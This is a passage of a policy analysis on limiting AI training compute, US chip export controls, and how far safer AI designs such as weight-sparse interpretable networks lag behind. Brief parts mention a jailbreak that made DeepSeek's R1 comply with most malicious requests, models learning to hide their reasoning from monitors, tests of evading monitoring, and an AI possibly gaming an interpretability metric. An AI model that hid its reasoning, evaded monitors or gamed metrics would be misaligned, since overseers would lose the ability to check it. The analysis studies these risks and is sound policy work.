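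The formula requires a known value for h and a single scale of harm, which regulators often lack. They can limit the damage from a wrong guess by setting an end date for the interim substitute from the start. Governments did this for HCFCs in 1992, when many companies were just beginning to use them. By contrast, HFC-134a was on sale for about 25 years before the treaty limited it.

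## Limits on AI training: proposals and export controls

No government has yet capped training compute, so nobody has been able to measure how long a safer design takes to replace a restricted one. There are proposals for limits, some with exact numbers. US export controls are a partial experiment. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have had to train their models with fewer and slower chips than their American rivals.

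### Proposals since 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the lowest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to control it, which may take decades. Their draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The limit for further training of a finished model is 10^23. Existing models stay in use, but the ban would cover new models trained with less computation than some that companies already release for free. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

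The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, together worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips, each running at half its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^22 operations in two weeks, so a hidden group of that size could break the monitoring rule. It could hardly break the ban, because reaching 10^24 operations would take four years. The draft restricts some AI research too, because better algorithms could make models more capable within the limits.

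The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives much higher limits as an example, with 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. The second is about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. In their place he wants "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine all three. Under his proposal, developers of systems that do combine them would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without negligence, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability.

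In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter gives no threshold, but a week later the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered several. One option requires companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so a company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors.

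Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of training. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar delay counted in days.

The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require companies to keep that chance below 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. But nobody can check such an estimate the way an auditor can check a share of compute, and companies would press the assessors for low figures.

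Shares of compute are not simple to check either. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company cuts the share it spends on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. They think companies could cheat a basic audit, and that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. Someone also has to define which work counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI. A limit on the share also allows more capabilities work as the company's computing power grows. If that power rose 2.5-fold a year, as the power of newly sold chips has, 20% of it would equal today's 66% after about 16 months.

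*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would ban AI systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

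| Proposal | What it restricts | What does the work instead | Support for safer designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, chips, some research | Existing models | Time for safety research |
| Aguirre | Training and running compute | Tool AI | Protection from liability; public and non-profit development |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | Compute spent on improving models | Existing models | 25% of compute for published safety research |
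| AI Futures Project, delay | Use of new models in AI research | Older models | None |
| AI Futures Project, risk ceiling | Estimated risk | Any design that is safe enough | Safer companies may advance faster |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Not named | None |
| Sanders and Casar | Capabilities | Not named | None in their summary |

Only Aguirre names a new kind of AI as the substitute. The 25% minimum is closest to the research subsidy that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend alongside a restriction, but it would fund safety research in general, and much of that funding would go toward making the existing kind of AI safer.

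### Limiting an input

A refinery that used half as much lead put about half as much lead into the air. But the computing operations used to train an AI model do no harm themselves, so the model is just as dangerous if a developer learns to train it with half as many.

A developer can respond to a compute cap by training more efficiently, by moving work into stages that the cap doesn't count, by copying abilities from an existing model, or by building a different kind of system. Only the last is a substitution, and it is probably the hardest. The CFC treaty also led users to economise. Garages, for example, began to recover the gas from car air conditioners. But in that case, every kilogram saved helped protect the ozone layer.

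A ban on the product avoids this problem, since efficient training does not help a company whose finished model is illegal. But someone has to define which models are illegal and recognise them. The Sanders and Casar bill lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system unlawful. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. Which systems it would ban therefore depends heavily on how the traits are worded, whereas a regulator can count training operations, even before a model exists.

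In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a middle option. Companies would agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training, before later training teaches it to do tasks. They would not go below a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that much of what makes a model capable does not show up in its loss. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

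Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone might lead companies to train smaller models and then put them through heavier later training, which could make them less safe. This risk of regrettable substitution is a good reason for any cap to count all training stages together. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

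### How low a cap would have to be

Kaplan's figure of under 10^26 operations for most of Anthropic's 2026 models was lower than outsiders had generally guessed. The figure includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of what the disclosure means for agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

Aguirre's example cap of 10^27 would therefore have allowed those models at least ten times the compute they used. A cap of 10^26 would have affected only the largest. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models used about 3 × 10^26, but Anthropic has not published a figure. A cap would have to be below 10^26 to limit most of the company's 2026 models, and possibly far below, since some of them used much less.

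Anthropic has similarly recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10^25 training operations, because a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, any cap on training operations would constrain those competitors first.

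A fixed cap also loosens with time. Suppose a model takes F operations today, the cap is C, and the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of g each year. The same capability fits under the cap after

t = ln(F/C)/ln(g) years.

If the operations needed to train a model halve every nine months, g is about 2.5. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then fit under a cap of 10^25 after two and a half years, and under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 after five. They want to restrict research for this reason, and they say negotiators could change the thresholds.

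These times may be too short, because many improvements in algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but gives a fourfold improvement at 10^25. Developers under a low cap would gain less from such designs, and they could not run the large experiments that show which designs are worth using.

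### Chip sales to China

The American export controls restricted chips, one step further back than training. These were the main changes up to January 2026.

| Date | Change in the rules | What Nvidia could then sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for chips that combine high processing speed with fast links to other chips | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Test based on processing speed and density, whatever the speed of the links | H20, with about 15% of the H100's processing speed |
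| December 2024 | New controls on high-speed memory and chip-making equipment | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Almost nothing until the government relented that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 | H200, where licensed |

The first rule had a large gap. For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which was well suited to training because it calculated about as fast as the H100 and differed mainly in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The rules also never limited how much training any single model could receive, so a company with few chips could still train a large model by running them for longer. The controls made chips scarce, which had the effects of a higher price.

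### How far behind Chinese models have been

The lag depends on which models one compares and on which tests. These are rough figures.

| Date | Approximate lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 14 months | First Chinese models about level with GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| December 2024 | 7 months | DeepSeek-V3, about level with GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| January 2025 | 4 months | DeepSeek-R1, about level with o1 (previewed September 2024) |
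| November 2025 | 6 months | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | 4–8 months | Estimate by the AI Futures Project |

Epoch AI's own index shows a similar lag, averaging 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranging from 4 to 14 months. The lag shrank while the rules were getting stricter and has shown no clear trend since early 2025.

This does not prove that the controls failed. Chips last for years, so a rule about new sales takes time to have an effect. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s and published fourteen months after the government closed the gap in the first rule that had allowed their sale. No one knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls, and they might have caught up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The company wrote in its December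 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

### Training with fewer operations

DeepSeek published unusually detailed accounts of its methods. It reported that V2, released in May 2024, cost 42.5% less to train than its previous large model and needed 93% less memory to keep track of a conversation. V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. It also does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster.

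A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each piece of text. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published five months before DeepSeek's V3, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than eleven times as many as V3, and did worse on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. The well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 covers only the final run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and excludes earlier research.

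Some of these savings were clearly a response to the controls. The H800's main handicap was its slow links, so DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and arranged the model so that each piece of text needed at most four machines at a time. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this.

The larger savings are harder to attribute to the controls. Networks that use only some of their parameters at a time date from well before 2022, and American companies were also working on them and on low-precision arithmetic. In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3 cost about as much to train as the normal fall in training costs would predict. He favors the controls, so he had an interest in saying this, but his company's record since then supports his argument. Anthropic had far better access to chips than DeepSeek, yet it trained most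 of its 2026 models with fewer operations than outsiders had assumed. Efficient training helps even a company with plenty of chips, which can use the savings to run more experiments or train a better model.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and imitation

Four other things could explain why Chinese developers kept up, and they matter to different degrees.

Stockpiles and legal purchases probably explain most of what happened up to early 2025. DeepSeek's parent company, an investment fund, had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the controls began. In 2023 the largest Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips that they could still buy. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s in about two months. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the rules largely allow.

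Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for almost five clusters the size of the one that trained V3. But the range is too wide to show how much of China's progress depended on smuggled chips, and DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a type of chip that was legal when it went on sale.

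The lag has probably stayed short mainly because Chinese developers can learn from American models. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and they can read American research. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That August, four senators from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped advancing, China would take about a year to close its gap of four to eight months. This implies that Chinese developers would advance only a third to two-thirds as fast without new American work to learn from. The estimate is a judgement, so I would not put much weight on the exact fractions.

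Up to 2025, Chinese-made chips explain the least. Huawei's Ascend chips could run finished models well enough but were harder to train models on. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on them in 2025, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Domestic chips matter more for the future, because the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even while its chips were worse. This is the kind of protected early market that Robinson's model calls for. The most lasting substitution the controls cause may be Huawei chips for Nvidia chips.

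### Cheaper or safer

Chinese developers who were short of chips worked on saving compute, just as high energy prices had led inventors to work on saving energy. They kept building large general-purpose models, and by 2025 they were building agents. None of DeepSeek's main innovations made a model narrower, less autonomous or easier to inspect. V3.2 added a way to skip most of a long text, which makes the model cheaper to run. In its V3.2 report, the company said it planned to make up for the model's gaps in knowledge by using more training compute.

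An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages while it reasoned, which made the reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek rewarded the next version for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered its performance. Readable reasoning helps people check what a model is doing, so this is a small example of a developer giving up some performance for something close to safety. But DeepSeek made the change for users' convenience, not because of a chip shortage.

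There is some evidence that the cheaper models were less safe. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls, so the center is not a neutral judge. The result also doesn't show that scarcity was the cause. DeepSeek may have cared less about safeguards or had less experience with them.

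The controls were unlikely to produce safer designs because they did not reward safety. A narrow or easily inspected model needed the same scarce chips as any other, and Chinese developers were competing for customers who could also use American general-purpose models. Similarly, the American aerosol ban of 1978 led companies to adopt the cheapest lawful spray rather than develop new refrigerants. The chip controls do show that when a rule makes an input scarce and requires nothing else, developers can make the incumbent technology cheaper within two or three years.

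### If the cap bound everyone

AI capability in China has probably grown faster under the export controls than it would under a cap that applied to every country. Chinese developers always had stronger models to imitate, because American companies went on training without limits. Under a universal cap nobody would be ahead, and developers could copy only the models that existed when it began. Chinese developers also got around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, which would be harder under a cap with real monitoring.

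On the other hand, the controls led only some of the world's AI researchers to work on saving compute, whereas a universal cap would give all of them a reason to, including those at the companies with the most money and experience. Efficiency could then improve faster than it has so far, unless the cap also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose. The Chinese case does not show which effect would be larger.

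The effect on the kind of AI that companies build is even less certain. Chinese developers had a strong reason to stay with general-purpose models, because their rivals were selling better ones. Under a universal cap, a company could no longer lose customers to a rival that simply trained a bigger model, so a specialised system that does one job well with little compute might look more attractive. But the company could still lose customers to a rival that trained a general-purpose model more cleverly. Aguirre's liability rules and the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling are attempts to change this incentive to build general-purpose models, and the export controls include no similar measure.

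## How far behind safer AI designs are

A rule that rewards safety can move AI companies to a safer design only if a working one exists. Researchers have proposed several safer designs, but most are at an early stage. The best-measured is a kind of network that people can read, and it performs far worse than current designs.

### Networks that people can read

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its artificial neurons. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost every weight is in use and a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things, which makes it extremely hard to trace how the network reached an answer.

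*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI whose weights are mostly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which a person can follow.

The networks learned to continue Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while it still gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining part, called the circuit, was about a sixteenth the size of circuits in dense networks of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. Disabling the few neurons in a circuit badly damaged the full network's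 performance on that task, which is good evidence that the network relies on the circuit to do it.

The researchers also predicted a failure from reading a circuit. One network determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. It did, and the network closed too few brackets. Dense networks of similar ability failed in the same way.

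These are small successes. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and picked them because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense networks. Its dense comparison model, Pythia-70m, has only 70 million weights.

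Gao and colleagues' networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of the same capability. A request that costs one cent on a dense model would cost between $1 and $10.

Some of that compute is wasted because the chips spend most of their time multiplying by zero. Each training step involves three large multiplications of roughly equal size, and skipping the zeros could shorten only two of them. Even if those two took no time, the compute needed would fall by two-thirds at most, narrowing a 300-fold gap to 100-fold. Gao and colleagues think an approximation might shorten the third.

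Researchers working on sparse models would like to build readable ones as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A sparse equivalent would have taken 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 with the methods of that time. Training would need to become 30 to 300 times more efficient to fit under the cap of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

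The gap could also be different for a modern model. Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss, a measure Kaplan criticised for missing much of what makes a model capable. The figure of 100 to 1,000 therefore doesn't show how much worse a sparse model would be at the work people now pay for.

### Designs whose cost is harder to state

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. The Scientist AI would have no goals and few ways of acting. People could also ask it to explain an answer, and then to explain that explanation in turn.

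The paper presents a design and a research plan but no trained system, so its case for safety rests on argument and any performance gap can't be measured. It also acknowledges that agent-like behaviour could arise in subtle ways. If that happened at scale, the switch would be a regrettable substitution.

Other researchers want systems that come with a mathematical proof that their outputs will meet a written specification, provided that a stated model of the systems' surroundings is correct. Finding the proof takes extra work, and users lose any action that would have been fine but that nobody can prove safe. Both drawbacks depend on the task, so a single performance gap for the whole class would mean little. Engineers can specify in a few lines what a valve controller must never do, but nobody can do that for good medical advice.

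Readable reasoning is much closer to current practice. Many recent models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, and people or other AI systems can monitor those steps. The AI Futures Project names two ways to keep the steps useful for monitoring. Developers would not penalise a model for what it writes in them, since that could teach it to hide its reasoning. They also would not let it reason at length in a form people cannot read.

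The AI Futures Project describes safer AI designs as more expensive, but its figure of a tenfold loss of efficiency is only an illustration. DeepSeek's R1 model performed slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for reasoning in a single language, which suggests that some kinds of readability reduce performance only a little. The loss is small while the best models reason in ordinary text anyway, but it could grow. If developers found that models reasoned better in strings of numbers, models limited to readable text would lag by the size of that improvement.

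### How long the gap would take to close

If a safer design needs P times as much compute as the incumbent for the same capability, the parity time is

T = ln P / (ln g − ln h).

Here g is the factor by which the substitute's efficiency improves each year, and h is the corresponding factor for the incumbent. If g is 6 and h is 2, the gap shrinks by a factor of three each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated h for today's models. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, in which the members differ in size but share a training recipe, to see how capability rises with compute:

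capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

The average value of k is 0.168. Among the leading models, b, which measures the quality of the algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

| Substitute's yearly gain | Incumbent's yearly gain | Years to close a gap of 10 | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
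| 6-fold | None | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2-fold | None | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 6-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 9-fold | 6-fold | 5.7 | 11 | 17 |
| 6-fold | 6-fold | Never | Never | Never |

The substitute's rates in this table are assumptions. Even the incumbent's rate is very uncertain, because k differs a lot between the three Llama families, each of which has only four models. Ho and colleagues' range is from no gain to 50-fold a year. If the incumbent stopped improving, a substitute gaining 50-fold a year would close a 1,000-fold gap in less than two years.

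The top row assumes that the incumbent stops improving, but a compute cap would only slow it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gain about 0.55 points of capability a year, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 if training compute stayed fixed. A gain as large as that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 1.9 years at the first rate and 3.5 years at the second. By these estimates, a cap that held training compute fixed would slow the incumbent by a little less than half. Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's internal data, also writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

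Tighter rules leave gaps too. Under the AI Futures Project's strictest option, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, and nobody could train a new frontier model. The group notes that people would still find more efficient ways to run existing models. Better algorithms can also spread. *AI 2040*, the group's international plan, assumed that publishing them would be safe if inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN objects that clusters too small to monitor may soon be large enough to use them, given how few operations Anthropic's models take.

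To stop the incumbent from improving, a government would have to restrict research as well, as Scher and colleagues propose, or limit what finished models can do. It could instead fix the standard that the substitute has to meet. If users need only what the incumbent could do when the cap began, the incumbent's later improvements don't matter and the first two rows apply.

The cap can hold back the substitute. If a safer design needs 100 times as many operations as a dense model to perform equally well, then training it at a cap of 10^24 operations would only match a dense model trained with 10^22. A regulator could avoid this by giving approved designs a higher cap, but only if it could tell which designs deserved one.

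### Progress that both designs share

g and h are separate in the table, but many improvements help both designs. Cleaner training data, for example, would improve both sparse and dense transformers. A shared improvement raises g and h by the same factor and leaves the gap unchanged. Only improvements specific to the substitute close the gap, and improvements specific to the incumbent widen it.

The time a safer design needs to catch up depends on how much faster it improves than the incumbent, so a sixfold yearly gain across AI as a whole is little help in predicting it. If engineers also doubled the efficiency of the safer design alone each year, and nothing helped the incumbent alone, a 100-fold gap would close in 6.6 years and a 1,000-fold gap in 10.

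In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements, such as a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A design that is still a transformer can probably adopt most of these, and Gao and colleagues' sparse networks already use several.

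Such gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9. Gao and colleagues list several possible efficiency gains for a safer design, including better use of neurons that have stopped contributing and software that skips zeros. Multiplying the expected benefit of each would probably overstate their combined benefit too.

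The largest gain by far came from a change of design. Before transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. A safer design as different from the transformer as the LSTM is would need an equivalent gain of its own.

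### Gaps that grow with size

The gap between LSTMs and transformers depends on how much compute a developer uses.

| Scale of comparison | Extra compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Small experiment, easy target | 7.9 times |
| Small experiment, harder target | 29 times |
| Typical budgets of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Typical budgets of 2023 | About 352 times |

The last figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest network had only 29 million parameters. Compute for notable models rose about fourfold a year, so the last two rows imply, very roughly, that the gap grew by half with each tenfold rise in compute.

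If a safer design followed the same pattern, a 100-fold gap at 10^20 operations would grow to more than 1,000-fold at 10^26. Starting at 10^20 is realistic because Gao and colleagues worked at about that scale. Judging by their depth and width, most of the networks had about 400 million weights, including those set to zero, so one pass through the 35 billion pieces of training text would have taken a little under 10^20 operations.

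It is unclear whether sparse networks follow this pattern. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a network but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. However, they had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also acknowledge that very capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, the safety advantage could disappear even if the performance gap stayed the same.

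Gundlach and colleagues argue that a cap on compute could also substantially slow algorithmic progress if the largest gains appear only at large scale. They estimate that a decade of better algorithms may yield only a 20-fold gain for someone training with 10^16 operations, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a safer design would take 15 years to close a 100-fold gap, even if the incumbent stopped improving. The caps under discussion are far higher than 10^16 operations, so this is a pessimistic limit.

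The slowdown might affect dense models, the incumbent technology, more than sparse networks. Developers of dense models would already be at a cap of 10^24 operations and could not look for methods that work only above it. Sparse networks at 10^20 operations could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching the cap, so their developers could still learn from large experiments if someone paid for them.

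But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a cap could also lead researchers to overlook a good design because it does worse than its rivals in small experiments. A design can also look safe in small experiments and prove unsafe at full size, like the reactor fuel that passed its tests in small plates but swelled in full-sized ones.

### When AI does the research

So far we have treated g and h as constant, but the incumbent has been improving faster over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

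A newer cause is AI itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that since October 2025 the company's models have been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

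The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump, and that the acceleration is clear only with its unreleased models included.

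Doubling overall progress takes more than a doubling of algorithmic progress, because growth in compute supplies part of the total and has not sped up to match. Suppose compute contributes c to yearly growth and algorithms contribute a, both measured in logarithms. If c stays the same, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

2 + c/a.

This is 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 if they contribute equally. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the same range. A sixfold yearly gain becomes nearly 90-fold if it speeds up by a factor of 2.5, and about 18-fold with METR's lower figure of 1.4. These are rough numbers for one company, but they show how far h could move during a cap lasting several years.

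If AI speeds up work on both designs equally, the gap between them closes or widens faster, depending on which way it was already moving. With a 2.5-fold speedup, a substitute that had been gaining ninefold a year against the incumbent's sixfold would close a tenfold gap in 2.3 years instead of 5.7. A substitute that had been falling behind would fall behind 2.5 times as fast. If AI sped up only the incumbent's development by that much, and both designs had been gaining sixfold a year, the gap would widen about 15-fold a year.

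AI seems unlikely to help all fields of research equally. Cotra uses a simple model in which research output depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments. If experiments are held fixed, a tenfold increase in labour raises output only about threefold. Fields that depend more on labour, such as explaining circuits by hand, would gain more. Gao and colleagues expect that AI may have to take over that work for anyone to understand larger networks. Training sparse networks would gain less, because each experiment takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as one with a dense network of the same capability.

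Most of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Making a model more efficient is close to such a task, because a test score shows whether a change worked. It is harder to tell whether a change has made a model more understandable. Gao and colleagues measure this by circuit size, which they acknowledge misses part of what people mean by understanding. An AI system told to shrink circuits might do so without making them any clearer.

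For now, AI assistance probably helps the incumbent design more than safer ones. The companies with the strongest internal models are building the incumbent, and they have the compute to test the ideas those models generate. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A government could reduce this advantage by reserving compute and access to strong models for work on safer designs, much as Acemoglu and colleagues recommend subsidising clean research on the basis of their model.

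### Earlier changes of design

AI developers can change designs quickly. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and within about three years nearly all leading language models used it. Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known one, in September 2024. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers could make both changes in software, on chips they already had or were buying.

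Both changes also made models better immediately. At 2017 budgets, a transformer needed about 1/77 as much compute as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made models more expensive to run. Developers would lose more efficiency by switching to weight-sparse networks now than they would have lost by going back to LSTMs in 2017. These precedents show how fast developers adopt a better design, but they are much weaker evidence of how long a worse one takes to improve.

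The chips are better suited to dense networks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. A sparse network's scattered weights don't fit the fast circuits, so the software has to use the slower ones. Gao and colleagues found that using the slower circuits was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. The chips also have a faster mode for networks in which half the weights are zero in a regular pattern, but it at most doubles the speed.

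This is partly lock-in, because chip makers designed for the networks that customers already had. New chips could recover some of the difference, but not all of it, according to Gao and colleagues, because a chip for sparse networks needs extra space for wiring that can connect any weight to any circuit. They conclude that weight-sparse networks of the present kind are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. For this design, the rates in the table would fall toward zero before the gap closed, as in Robinson's example of a substitute whose cost levels off above the incumbent's.

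Gao and colleagues therefore also suggest using a sparse network to inspect a dense one. They trained a sparse network to match an already trained dense one, along with connections that translate each network's activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the part of the sparse network that records which quotation mark opened a piece of text, then translated that change into the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A test on a different feature had a weaker effect. A sparse companion could cover just one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and so would take far fewer resources to build than a readable copy of the whole model. It would not have to match the dense network's performance, because the dense network would stay in use.

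## Which historical conditions hold for AI

Nobody has yet replaced a restricted kind of AI with a safer one, so any estimate of how long that would take rests partly on analogies with other technologies. An analogy supports an estimate only if the features the two cases share helped to cause the historical outcome. For example, a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few now train the most capable AI models. This similarity matters only if having few producers made CFCs easier to replace.

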